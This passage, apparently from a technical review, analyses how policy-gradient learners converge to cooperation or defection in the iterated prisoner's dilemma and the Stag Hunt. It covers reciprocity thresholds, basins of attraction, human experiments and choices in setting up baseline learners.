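A learner that meets a strongly reciprocal partner raises both p₁ and q₁. It becomes more reciprocal only if the partner cooperates in more than half of the rounds. Otherwise q₁ rises faster than p₁, and the learner becomes more generous but less reciprocal, which makes it safer to exploit.

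The table shows such a pair learning with b = 2, c = 1 and a step size of 0.1. Player 1's initial strategy is to flip a coin, and player 2's is tit-for-tat.

| Updates | Player 1: p, q | Player 2: p, q | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.00 | 50%, 50% |
| 8 | 0.74, 0.73 | 0.50, 0.00 | 74%, 37% |
| 20 | 0.70, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.02 | 2%, 2% |
| 31 | 0.49, 0.00 | 0.04, 0.27 | 12%, 24% |
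| 42 | 0.25, 0.00 | 0.02, 0.00 | 0%, 0% |

At first player 1 learns to cooperate, as it should against tit-for-tat. But it cooperates almost equally often whether player 2 cooperated or defected, so player 2 loses nothing by defecting more. After eight updates, player 2's reciprocity has dropped just below 1/2, and player 1 starts learning to defect too.

Player 1 then becomes the reciprocal one. Because player 2 now rarely cooperates, player 1's learning changes almost only q₁, which drops to nearly zero while p₁ stays at 0.70. Player 2 responds by cooperating more, but mostly after defections, since defections are nearly all it sees. Player 1 exploits this until its own reciprocity falls below 1/2, and cooperation collapses again, from a lower peak than the first time.

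### Reciprocity changes slowly when both players defect

The run in the table ends with player 1 at p = 0.25, although neither player ever cooperates. p₁ has stopped moving because its gradient contains the factor f₂, the partner's rate of cooperation. When the partner never cooperates, player 1 never uses p₁, so changing it has no effect on the payoff.

Wolfe and Plotkin keep every probability between 0.001 and 0.999, so even defectors occasionally cooperate. Against a partner whose probabilities are all 0.001, a learner's probability of cooperating after a defection (q) falls 999 times as fast as its probability of cooperating after cooperation (p). A learner that meets a defector therefore becomes unlikely to cooperate after a defection long before it becomes unlikely to return cooperation.

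This can preserve reciprocity for a while, as it did for player 1 between updates 8 and 20, but it also makes lost reciprocity hard to rebuild. Suppose both players have q = 0.001 and p = 0.8, with b = 1 and c = 1/2. Both pass the test, so the gradient points towards more cooperation, but its component for q is about 0.82 and its component for p is only 0.004. The players therefore first learn to cooperate after defections, which lowers their reciprocity. This pair's reciprocity is far enough above 1/2 to withstand the loss, but a pair closer to that threshold may fall below it.

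Wolfe and Plotkin prove that any group of gradient learners who all have q at its minimum and reciprocity below c/b ends at always defect, whatever their learning rates. The learners can take a very long time to get there, because the gradient for p is of the order of the minimum probability. Their values of p may therefore still be substantial long after their behaviour has settled on defection.

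Learners that use logits take even longer, because their probabilities change slowly near 0 and 1. Learners that estimate the gradient from sampled rounds also rarely observe what happens after the partner cooperates, so their estimate for p is poor.

In the Stag Hunt, each player has only one probability and uses it every time, so no parameter falls out of use. Mutual hare is just as hard to leave by gradient steps as mutual defection, but learners do not first have to learn a response that they rarely practise.

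### Why cooperation is easier to lose than mutual stag

Mutual stag is a strict equilibrium because a player who switches to hare while the other keeps choosing stag does worse. With payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2, the threshold is 2/3, so learning restores mutual stag even if a disturbance lowers both players' probabilities of choosing stag to 0.7.

Mutual cooperation in the iterated dilemma is less stable. If two players with p = 1 cooperate in every round, neither ever uses q, the probability of cooperating after the other defects, so the gradient does not stop q from drifting. Their behaviour does not change while q stays below 1 − c/b. But if q drifts above that value, their reciprocity, p − q, is less than c/b, and after the next lapse they learn to defect.

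Occasional mistakes make q matter again, but learning then raises q, which weakens reciprocity. As long as reciprocity exceeds c/b, the gradient points towards more cooperation in every situation, including after a defection. The players therefore become more forgiving until q reaches 1 − c/b, where reciprocity equals c/b.

This endpoint is a form of generous tit-for-tat, a policy that always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that, among policies with p at its maximum, it is the only one at which the gradient for q is zero for every player. A player who uses it gives the partner the same average payoff whatever the partner does. The partner therefore neither gains nor loses by switching to another policy, so the gradient does not correct a small disturbance.

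We can follow a disturbance exactly if both players have the same policy and learning rate. Their shared cooperation rate is then f = q/(1 − p + q), and dividing one component of the gradient by the other gives

dq/dp = (1 − f)/f = (1 − p)/q

The quantity (1 − p)² + q² therefore stays constant, so the pair (p, q) moves along a circular arc centred on tit-for-tat. The pair moves towards p = 1 when reciprocity is above c/b and towards q = 0 when reciprocity is below c/b.

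At c/b = 1/2, generous tit-for-tat is the point (1, 0.5). If a disturbance raises q to 0.51, reciprocity falls to 0.49 and the pair follows an arc of radius 0.51 down to (0.49, 0), where neither player cooperates. If it instead lowers q to 0.49, the pair keeps cooperating.

Wolfe and Plotkin prove that identical learners who fall below c/b in this way never return to generous tit-for-tat if their steps are not too large. In a simulation with 250 identical learners, an increase in q of one millionth started the collapse. Their populations with varied learning rates did recover, so the result applies to learners who move together, not to generous tit-for-tat in every setting.

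### Policies that also depend on the player's own last move

The arcs also show where a program would end if it trained one reactive policy against a copy of itself. At c/b = 1/2, every start more than 1/2 away from tit-for-tat leads to mutual defection, and these starts cover 80% of the square. Another 11% lead to full cooperation. The remaining 9% or so stop at partial cooperation, with reciprocity exactly at c/b, but two separate learners would not stay there, because any small difference between their reciprocities would grow. At c/b = 0.1, about 36% of starts lead to full cooperation and about 36% to mutual defection.

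LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) study the corresponding problem for all memory-one policies in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*. They model a population that shares one policy and changes it along the payoff gradient, which is mathematically the same as training against a copy. They set c/b = 0.1 and try nine values for each of the policy's four probabilities, which gives 6,561 policies.

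All four components of the gradient were negative at 3,269 of these points (about half) and positive at 1,424 (22%). Most of the others had mixed signs, so that players would learn, for example, to cooperate more after mutual cooperation and less after other outcomes. The cooperation rate was falling at 4,677 points and rising at 1,876, even though players who cooperated gave up only a tenth of the benefit they provided.

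Again, the direction of the first step does not determine the outcome. In their second calculation, LaPorte et al. followed each path until it stopped or reached the boundary, where one of the probabilities is 0 or 1.

| Where the path ended | Starting policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation (always cooperate after CC) | 1,835 | 28% |
| Full defection (always defect after DD) | 1,375 | 21% |
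| Elsewhere on the boundary | 2,964 | 45% |
| A resting point in the interior | 387 | 6% |

The largest group is unresolved because a real learner would keep moving along the boundary after reaching it. Cooperating also gives up little payoff here, and both players share a policy. Both conditions favour cooperation, so the 28% can't be used to predict what two separate learners would do at the usual payoffs.

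LaPorte and colleagues prove two results about where such learning can stop. The first concerns the interior, where all four probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. A policy there is a resting point exactly when

p_CC + p_DD = p_CD + p_DC

b(p_CC − p_CD) = c(1 − p_CC + p_DC)

These are the conditions for an equalizer, a policy that gives its partner the same payoff whatever the partner does. For a reactive policy, the first condition always holds and the second becomes p − q = c/b. Every interior resting point in this game therefore has the same neutral support as generous tit-for-tat, meaning that a player loses nothing by moving away from it.

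The second result is about policies with p_CC = 1. Two copies of such a policy end up cooperating in every round, so they stop using the other three probabilities, and the gradient for those becomes zero. Cooperation then survives small changes if the gradient still pushes p_CC upwards, which depends on the three unused probabilities. This condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium, which also rules out gains from large changes.

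For example, suppose b = 10, c = 6, and both players cooperate with probabilities 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 after CC, CD, DC and DD. Mutual cooperation gives each player 4 per round. A player who switched to always defecting would get 5, because the partner would still cooperate half the time, so this pair of policies is not an equilibrium. But a player who only slightly lowers the probability of cooperating after CC gets less than 4. A gradient learner makes only small changes, so it would keep cooperating.

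The donation game also has a symmetry. If we swap cooperation with defection and reverse time, every learning path becomes another valid path. Each policy that stably maintains full cooperation therefore has a counterpart at full defection that learners move away from. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024) prove in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* that the symmetry holds for policies with any fixed length of memory.

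*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) gives the best count of how often two separate learners with memory-one policies come to cooperate. Each learner tries a small random change to its policy and keeps it if its own payoff rises, rather than calculating a gradient. With b = 2 and c = 1, about 6% of 100,000 random pairs reached mutual cooperation, and pairs that started at always defect stayed there.

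The starting policies may explain part of the difference between this 6% and the 1.1% for reactive pairs. The 2022 simulations drew starting probabilities from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. For reactive policies, this would raise the chance that a given player's reciprocity exceeds 1/2 from 12.5% to about 18%, and the chance that both players' reciprocities exceed 1/2 from 1.6% to about 3.4%.

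### Endpoints at which one learner exploits the other

Besides mutual cooperation and mutual defection, two learners can settle at a stable outcome in which one cooperates much less than the other and earns more, although both use the same learning rule. Fujimoto and Kaneko found such outcomes for separate learners with reactive policies, whose updates follow the payoff gradient multiplied by p(1 − p) or q(1 − q).

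The exploitative endpoints are stable only if defecting gains more against a cooperator (T − R) than against a defector (P − S). The usual payoffs (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1) meet this condition, since T − R is 2 and P − S is 1. In the donation game both differences equal c, so these endpoints are not stable.

In the most unequal case at the usual payoffs, the exploiter cooperates in 1/4 of the rounds and the exploited player in 2/3. The exploiter's average payoff is 13/4, more than the 3 each player gets under mutual cooperation. The exploited player's average is 7/6, slightly more than the 1 each gets under mutual defection.

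These rates imply that the exploiter plays (3/8, 0) and the exploited player plays (1, 5/9), so their degrees of reciprocity are 3/8 and 4/9. The general threshold gives the same two numbers at these cooperation rates. Each player reciprocates just enough that the other gains nothing from a small change. If the exploited player cooperated less, the exploiter would too, and the exploited player's gain from cooperating less would only just offset its loss from the exploiter's response.

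Small differences in the starting policies can determine which player exploits the other. In one set of runs, Fujimoto and Kaneko raised R to 3.25, started player 1 at (0.9, 0.1), and varied only player 2's initial probability of cooperating after a defection.

| Player 2's starting policy | Outcome |
|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.10) | Full cooperation |
| (0.9, 0.25) | Player 1 exploits player 2 |
| (0.9, 0.65) | Full cooperation, after a period of exploitation |
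| (0.9, 0.70) | Player 2 exploits player 1 |

In the second run, both players first became more cooperative, but player 2 became so forgiving that player 1 could profit by defecting. In the third, player 1 exploited player 2 further, and player 2 responded by cooperating less after defections until both returned to cooperation. In the fourth, player 2 punished too much and began exploiting player 1 instead. The basins in this game therefore do not have a simple boundary like the separatrix of the Stag Hunt. When R was 2.5, the lowest value the usual definition allows, hardly any of the plotted starts led to full cooperation, and the cooperative region grew as R rose.

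Fujimoto and Kaneko's analysis shows where learning can end, but not how often random pairs end there. At the usual payoffs, the most exploitative pair earns about 2.2 per player, the same average as a group in which 60% of pairs cooperate and 40% defect. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter has to look at each player's cooperation rate within each pair.

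## Choosing payoffs and game length so that the two games can be compared

If a learning rule cooperates more often in one game than in the other, the payoffs may be the only reason. Comparing the games therefore requires a common measure of difficulty. Economists get one by allowing players in the iterated dilemma only two strategies, which turns it into a Stag Hunt with its own cooperation threshold. By this measure, the usual iterated dilemma is much easier than the Stag Hunt, yet gradient learners cooperate less often in it.

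### The iterated dilemma with two strategies

Suppose each player chooses once, before the first round, between always defect and grim trigger. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, and then defects forever. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and a continuation probability of γ = 0.9, two grim players earn 3 per round for ten rounds on average, or 30 each in total. A defector who meets a grim player earns 5 in the first round and then 1 per round, for a total of 14. The grim player earns 0 in the first round and then 1 per round, for a total of 9. Two defectors earn 10 each.

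| γ | Grim against grim | Grim against defector | Defector against grim | Defector against defector | Cooperation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1/2 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 1/17 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 19 | 24 | 20 | 1/37 |

Each row is a Stag Hunt in which grim trigger takes the place of stag. At γ = 0.9, a player who wrongly defects against a grim partner loses 16, and one who wrongly plays grim against a defector loses 1. Grim therefore pays if the partner plays it with a probability above 1/(16 + 1). At γ = 0.6 either mistake costs 1, so the threshold is 1/2. In general,

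threshold = (P − S) / [(P − S) − (T − R) + γ(R − P)/(1 − γ)]

Grim loses P − S once against a defector, however long the game lasts, while its reward for meeting another grim player grows with the number of rounds. For the payoffs used here, when γ is above 1/2, grim earns more than always defect if the share of grim players exceeds (1 − γ)/(3γ − 1). When γ is below 1/2, always defect earns more against both strategies and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

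Skyrms worked through the same reduction with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 2 at γ = 0.6 and got a threshold of 2/3, the same as in the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2. Tit-for-tat could replace grim without changing these numbers, because the two strategies behave identically against themselves and against always defect.

Economists often call this threshold the size of the basin of attraction of always defect. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) defines that basin as the range of beliefs about the probability of meeting a grim partner for which always defect has the higher expected payoff. This differs from the share of starting policies from which two learners end at defection. If two gradient learners each adjusted their probability of choosing grim, with a threshold of 1/17, they would end at defection from only 2/289 (0.7%) of uniformly distributed starting points.

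### Why a low threshold does not rescue a gradient learner

Nearly all of McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's pairs with exact gradients, described in the previous section, learned to defect, although they played for these payoffs in games averaging 10,000 rounds. The threshold in such a game is about 1/20,000, which implies that learners should nearly always cooperate.

The two-strategy calculation leaves out most of what those pairs had to learn. A learner choosing between grim and always defect in effect has a memory-one policy that always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after any other outcome, so it can adjust only its opening move. A learner that starts from a random policy must also learn how often to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes.

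Relaxing just one of the four shows how much depends on them. In this version, both players cooperate with probability k after mutual cooperation and still defect after every other outcome. The round after mutual cooperation is then worth k(3 − k) more to each player, on average, than mutual defection, and both players cooperate again with probability k². At γ = 0.9, mutual cooperation therefore raises each player's expected discounted payoff from the next round onward by k(3 − k)/(1 − 0.9k²), compared with having defected. Opening with cooperation can be better than opening with defection only if 0.9 times this amount exceeds T − R, which is 2.

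| k | Cooperation threshold for the opening move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | None: defecting always earns more |

At k = 0.6 the game is no longer a Stag Hunt. Random policies have an average k of only 0.5, and on average they do not punish defectors at all. Learning does not necessarily raise k either, because when both players have the same k, the gradient raises it only if it starts above 0.68.

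Making the game longer lowers the grim threshold towards zero, but it helps a learner much less if its partner has a reactive policy. Such a partner reciprocates cooperation one round later, so in the donation game cooperating benefits the learner only if the partner's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/(γb). The table compares the two measures for b = 2 and c = 1, with learners that take gradient steps on probabilities.

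| γ | Grim threshold | Starts reaching cooperation with two strategies | Reciprocity needed | Random reactive policies that have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 22% | 0.83 | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 97.5% | 0.56 | 9.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99.98% | 0.51 | 12.2% |

However long the game, the required reciprocity never falls below c/b = 0.5.

The grim threshold also depends on which two strategies we allow. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) proves that when players are patient and rarely make mistakes, some other strategy can reduce grim's basin to almost nothing. A low threshold therefore means that grim does well against always defect, but it might not survive among a wider range of strategies.

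### What people do in the two games

For human players, the threshold is a fairly good guide. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play between 23 and 77 iterated dilemmas each, with a partner chosen at random for each game. They fixed S, T and P at 12, 50 and 25 and varied R and the continuation probability, which gave six treatments with three sessions each.

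| γ | R | Cooperation threshold | First-round cooperation, first game | First-round cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 32 | None: defecting always earns more | 34% | 10% |

The threshold was only weakly related to how much subjects cooperated at first, but cooperation over the whole session fell almost steadily as the threshold rose. Even when the threshold was below one half, which made grim risk-dominant, subjects in three of the nine sessions cooperated less in the last game than in the first.

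Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) found the same pattern in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, which pooled data from 15 papers, including their own 2011 study, with 2,415 subjects and 32 treatments. By the seventh game, 56% of subjects cooperated in the first round where grim was risk-dominant, compared with 16% where it was not. But only about a third cooperated in the first round in two treatments with thresholds of 0.29 and 0.35.

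The threshold probably works for people because they start with reciprocal strategies. In the pooled data, always defect, grim and tit-for-tat made up most of the strategies in 15 of the 17 treatments with estimates. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, by Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, predicts human cooperation well by assuming that experience changes only the first move of each game, and that later moves depend only on the previous round's outcome. A learner like this is very close to the one in the two-strategy calculation, which has one adjustable number, and very unlike a gradient learner that starts with five adjustable numbers set at random.

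In one-shot Stag Hunts, people can respond to features of the payoffs that do not affect the threshold. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) gave each of 192 subjects one of three payoff tables to play for 75 periods. R was 45 and S was 0 in every table, while T and P were 42 and 12, 40 and 20, or 35 and 40. The threshold is 0.8 in all three, but choosing the wrong action loses more than three times as much in the last table as in the first.

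In data from Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim's *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (2020), 71% of subjects chose stag by the eighth period with the first table, 55% with the second and 31% with the third. The 71% also includes subjects from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs. For a gradient learner with exact gradients, the choice of table affects only how fast it learns.

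People may have responded to hare becoming safer rather than to the size of the incentive. Hare's two possible payoffs were 30 points apart in the first table and only 5 apart in the last. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* reports an experiment that separated the two changes. Increasing the incentive alone did not affect choices, but changing the relative spread of the two actions' payoffs affected them sharply. The exact gradient depends only on average payoffs, so this spread would not affect it, though it could add noise to gradients estimated from sampled games.

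Dal Bó and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which subjects played 16 Stag Hunts at once for 15 periods. In the last period, the share of subjects choosing stag ranged from 9% at a threshold of 0.91 to 97% at 0.24. Subjects who played only one of these games at a time chose stag much more often. At a threshold of 0.62, for example, the share choosing stag in the last period was only 20% when subjects played all 16 games, but it was high when they played only that game.

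We can use these experiments to choose payoffs that cover a useful range of difficulty, but not to predict how often a gradient learner will cooperate, because the subjects already knew how to reciprocate and also learned from many partners. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with another kind of learner, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of following a policy gradient. The Q-learning algorithms tended to cooperate less than people in the iterated dilemma, particularly when cooperation was risky, and often used different strategies.

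### Longer strategies when the game can restart

Giving players longer strategies can also shrink the basin of defection, at least when punishment is built into the rules of the game. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies a large population in which each member follows a fixed sequence of m actions and then repeats the last one forever. Paired players work through their sequences together, and both start over whenever their actions differ. The mix of sequences changes by replicator dynamics.

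A restart punishes a defector only if the opening rounds have lower payoffs than mutual cooperation, so a stable cooperative sequence has to begin with mutual defection, which the paper calls a hazing period. The payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for that cooperator. With almost no discounting, one round of hazing is too short to deter defection, because a player who defects each time the hazing ends alternates between 1 and 5 and averages 3, the same as a player who cooperates. With two rounds of hazing, the defector earns 1, 1 and 5, an average of 7/3, and would earn more by cooperating.

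To limit the basin of pure defection, Russell and his co-authors compare it with the nearest cooperative sequence, which defects m − 1 times and then cooperates forever. Every other sequence cooperates earlier and so gives these two the same payoff. Whether pure defection gains on its neighbour therefore depends only on how common each of the two is. They form another small Stag Hunt, with a cooperation threshold of 1/(1 + φ), where

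φ = [(R − P)(γ + γ² + … + γ^(m−1)) − (T − R)] / P

If every starting mixture of sequences is equally likely, pure defection can take over from at most a fraction 1/(1 + φ) of them. With the payoffs used here and γ close to 1, this bound is 1/(2m − 3), where m is the number of actions in a sequence. For three actions the bound is 1/3, which is also the exact fraction. For seven it is 1/11, and it goes to zero as m grows.

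Populations that escape pure defection do not usually reach the best sequence, in which cooperation starts as early as is safe. At m = 7 there are 17 stable sequences, and in simulations from 100,000 starting points, those with longer hazing periods had the largest basins of attraction. The best sequence's basin shrank as m increased.

Accidental restarts also limit the benefit of longer sequences. If the interaction restarts with probability ε even when the players agree, the upper limit on pure defection's basin no longer goes to zero. At ε = 0.1 it levels off at 1/17, which equals the grim threshold at γ = 0.9 because an accidental restart ends cooperation just as the end of the game would. Once ε reaches 1/2, no cooperative sequence is stable.

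In Russell and colleagues' model, the population contains every complete sequence from the start, and the restart rule automatically punishes deviations. A gradient learner has to develop its own cooperative policy, and it depends on a partner who may not have learned to punish. The model therefore does not show that a longer memory would make policy gradient cooperate.

### Matching the games in practice

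An experimenter should report the cooperation threshold for both games, the continuation probability, and the distribution of starting policies. For the iterated dilemma, the degree of reciprocity above which cooperating earns more than defecting is just as important, because a longer game can bring the grim-trigger threshold close to zero while barely changing the required reciprocity.

The simplest way to match the thresholds is to use the totals from the two-strategy table as the payoffs of a one-shot Stag Hunt. At γ = 0.9 these are 30, 9, 14 and 10. Dividing them by the average length of ten rounds gives 3, 0.9, 1.4 and 1, which keeps the threshold at 1/17 and puts the payoffs on the same scale as a single round. In this game, gradient steps on the probabilities reach stag from 99.3% of starting points drawn uniformly at random. If the same learning rule mostly defects in the full iterated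 dilemma at γ = 0.9, an unfavourable threshold can't be the reason.

Adjusting the iterated dilemma to match the Stag Hunt, rather than the reverse, works badly. The Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2 has a threshold of 2/3, and the iterated dilemma would need γ = 5/9 to have the same one. Games would then last 2.25 rounds on average, and two tit-for-tat players would no longer be in equilibrium.

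Policies usually differ between the games too. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* leaves memory out of its Stag Hunts because mutual stag is already an equilibrium without it, and remembering past rounds cannot create a better equilibrium. This is sensible for studying the Stag Hunt alone, but in a comparison the Stag Hunt learner adjusts one number while the dilemma learner adjusts five. Two extra runs would separate the effect of memory from that of the payoffs: a repeated Stag Hunt with memory-one policies, and an iterated dilemma in which the learner adjusts only its opening move and otherwise plays grim.

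Both games also need to be tested at several thresholds, preferably some below one half and some above. With gradient steps on the probabilities, 99.3% of starts reach stag when the payoffs are 3, 0.9, 1.4 and 1, 22% when they are 5, 0, 4 and 2, and 0.02% when they are 4, −100, 3 and 1. In the iterated dilemma, 1.1% of Wolfe and Plotkin's reactive pairs learned to cooperate, which is within this range. An experimenter could therefore make either game look harder by choosing one payoff table for each.

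## Setting up the baseline learner

Experimenters judge a new learning rule by comparing it with plain policy gradient, so anything that makes the plain learner defect more often also makes the new rule look better. Even in the Stag Hunt, the plain learner's cooperation rate varied from 27.0% to 31.25% across experiments by Shcherbinin and colleagues. Results can vary more in the iterated dilemma, because the experimenter also has to decide what the policy remembers and how a game begins and ends.

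### What the policy can remember

Suppose neither player's policy has memory, so one player cooperates with a fixed probability x and the other with a fixed probability y. Each player's expected payoff is then the same in every round, and their expected total is that payoff multiplied by the average number of rounds, 1/(1 − γ).

With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the gain from cooperating in a single round is −(1 + y), where y is the probability that the partner cooperates. In the repeated game it is −(1 + y)/(1 − γ), which is 20 times as large at γ = 0.95 but still negative for every y. The learner therefore still has an incentive to defect, as in the one-shot dilemma, and learns to do so faster because the incentive is larger.

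In such an experiment, every run ends in defection, whatever the starting point or γ. Wolfe and Plotkin point out that studies in which learning agents failed to cooperate in the iterated dilemma often considered only this one probability. We can infer little from those failures about learners that can reciprocate.

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) explain that a selfish partner keeps cooperating only if defecting now has consequences later. Defecting can't have later consequences if the players' policies depend on a state that doesn't reveal what they did.

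A policy that depends on the last n rounds needs 4ⁿ probabilities, not counting the opening moves. That is 4 for one round, 16 for two and 64 for three. Balabanova and colleagues say exact results are hard to obtain for longer memories because of this growth. Memory-one policies are therefore a sensible default.

Reactive policies, which ignore the player's own last move, are simpler still, but ignoring that move may itself reduce cooperation. Baek and colleagues found that remembering it helped cooperation in a model where strategies spread through a finite population. Their players didn't follow gradients, so the effect may be a different size in a gradient learner.

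### The first round

A memory-one policy has no previous round to condition on in the first round, so Foerster and colleagues add a separate start state, which gives the policy a fifth probability for the opening move. The start state favours neither outcome, but the fifth probability changes slowly during learning because players use it only once per game. At γ = 0.95, two players who choose every move by coin flip use each of the other four probabilities 4.75 times per game on average.

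Lerer and Peysakhovich begin each game as if both players had just cooperated. This favours cooperation, since two tit-for-tat players then cooperate from the start. If the game began as if both had defected, the same two players would defect in every round. A programmer can cause this by accident, for example by using a row of zeros as the policy's first-round input when zeros also stand for mutual defection.

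Wolfe and Plotkin's game has no end, and their players always have at least a small chance of making either move, so the opening has no lasting effect on the average payoff. But some policies score differently in an endless game than in a short one. Two tit-for-tat players who each make a mistake once in a thousand moves spend a quarter of an endless game in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 per round. In a 20-round game that opens with cooperation, they usually finish before the first mistake and average almost 3.

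### Starting policies

If we draw p and q uniformly, 12.5% of reactive policies have a degree of reciprocity above 1/2. If we draw their logits from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, only 4.5% do, and the chance that both players' policies do falls from 1.6% to 0.2%. Both methods count as "random initialisation", so a paper that uses the phrase without naming the distribution omits an important detail.

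If every probability starts at one half, neither player reciprocates at first. With exact gradients and identical learners, this start also makes every run the same, so a hundred random seeds provide only one observation. At c/b = 1/2, two reactive learners that start this way end in mutual defection.

LaPorte and colleagues proved that if a shared memory-one policy starts with equal probabilities of cooperating after CD and after DC, the payoff gradient keeps them equal. Two identical learners that start with a 50% chance of cooperating in every state follow the same path as a shared policy, so they can never learn tit-for-tat, which cooperates with probability 0 after CD and 1 after DC. They could still represent grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift. Noise in sampled gradients would make the two probabilities differ, but the players would still start without reciprocating.

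### A known last round

Fixed-length games are easy to program, but they have no cooperative equilibria if the players know which round is the last, because the reason to defect in that round then applies to the one before it, and so on back to the first. A memory-one policy that also takes the round number as input has separate probabilities for each round, for a total of 77 in a 20-round game.

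As learners with such policies train, they stop cooperating in the last rounds first and then in earlier ones. Lerer and Peysakhovich cite work by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker as evidence that people stop cooperating in the same way when they play many games of fixed length with new partners.

A memory-one policy that isn't given the round number can't treat the last round differently. If a player who otherwise cooperates defects once against tit-for-tat, it gains 2 immediately and loses 3 when the partner retaliates, so it comes out ahead only if the defection falls in the last round. In a 20-round game, occasional defection at unpredictable times therefore lowers the player's expected payoff. A recurrent network carries information from one round to the next and could learn to count the rounds, so a random game length is safer.

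A simulation of a discounted game also has to end after a finite number of rounds. At γ = 0.95, the rounds after the 20th carry 36% of the total weight and those after the 100th carry 0.6%. Stopping at 20 rounds would give future payoffs much less weight than the reported γ implies.

Published cooperation rates come from different game designs. Shcherbinin and colleagues, who describe their dilemma policy as finite-horizon, report a cooperation rate of 8% for the plain learner. Wolfe and Plotkin report 1.1%, but their game never ends, so the two rates measure different things.

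### An early sweep over the temptation to defect

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested policy gradient in a setup that avoided most of these problems. They used memory-one policies and started each game in the state that follows mutual cooperation. The game stopped with probability 0.05 after each round, so γ was 0.95. The players learned by REINFORCE, a policy gradient method that samples games and makes each chosen action more likely in proportion to the payoff that followed it.

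The payoffs are R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + w and S = −1.5w, where the number w varies the temptation to defect. When w is positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation has the highest joint payoff. When w is slightly negative, cooperating earns more than defecting in a single round, whatever the partner does.

Cooperation was robust only where it dominated. The learners updated their policies with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Ordinary gradient steps gave similar results but were more sensitive to the learning rate.

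The grim-trigger threshold can't explain why cooperation was fragile when w was positive. The table shows the threshold for four values of w, chosen here for illustration, at γ = 0.95. The last column gives the degree of reciprocity above which cooperating yields a higher payoff than defecting in a long game when both players cooperate half the time.

| w | S | T | Grim-trigger threshold | Reciprocity needed |
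|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.15 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 2 | −3 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

At w = 0.1, about 40% of uniformly drawn reactive policies have enough reciprocity, and both players have enough in about 16% of pairs. We therefore expect cooperation in some runs, but not most, when the temptation is small. When w falls below zero, mutual defection stops being an equilibrium, so learners can no longer settle there.

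The sweep is good evidence that plain policy gradient doesn't reliably learn to cooperate, even with memory, an uncertain ending and a cooperative opening. It doesn't measure the size of the cooperative basin at each temptation payoff. Measuring that would require exact gradients and a stated distribution of starting policies.

### When the state is an unreliable memory

Zhang, Ren and Li (2021), in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, reported much higher cooperation rates in a dilemma with even less memory. Before each round, both players see a shared signal of whether they both cooperated in the last round. The signal is wrong with probability ε. A policy therefore has only two probabilities, the chance of cooperating after a good signal and the chance after a bad one.

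The payoffs are R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2, which are those of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 after subtracting 2 from each. At γ = 0.95, always defecting is an equilibrium, and so is cooperating after a good signal and defecting after a bad one.

The learners took exact gradient steps on their probabilities of cooperating. Each player's probability of cooperating after a good signal started at a value drawn uniformly between 0.6 and 1, and its probability after a bad signal started at 0. Zhang, Ren and Li ran ten batches of 100 trials at each error rate. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across batches, next to the share we can calculate for small steps.

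| Signal error ε | Runs that reached cooperation | Calculated share | Partner's cooperation needed after a good signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.8% ± 5.1 | 46% | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 66.3% ± 4.3 | 67% | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 77.4% ± 2.8 | 78% | 0.73 |

The calculation is short because the probability of cooperating after a bad signal stays at 0. When the partner is certain to defect, cooperating lowers a player's payoff and cannot improve the next signal. So each player adjusts only its probability of cooperating after a good signal, which we call a for player 1 and b₂ for player 2.

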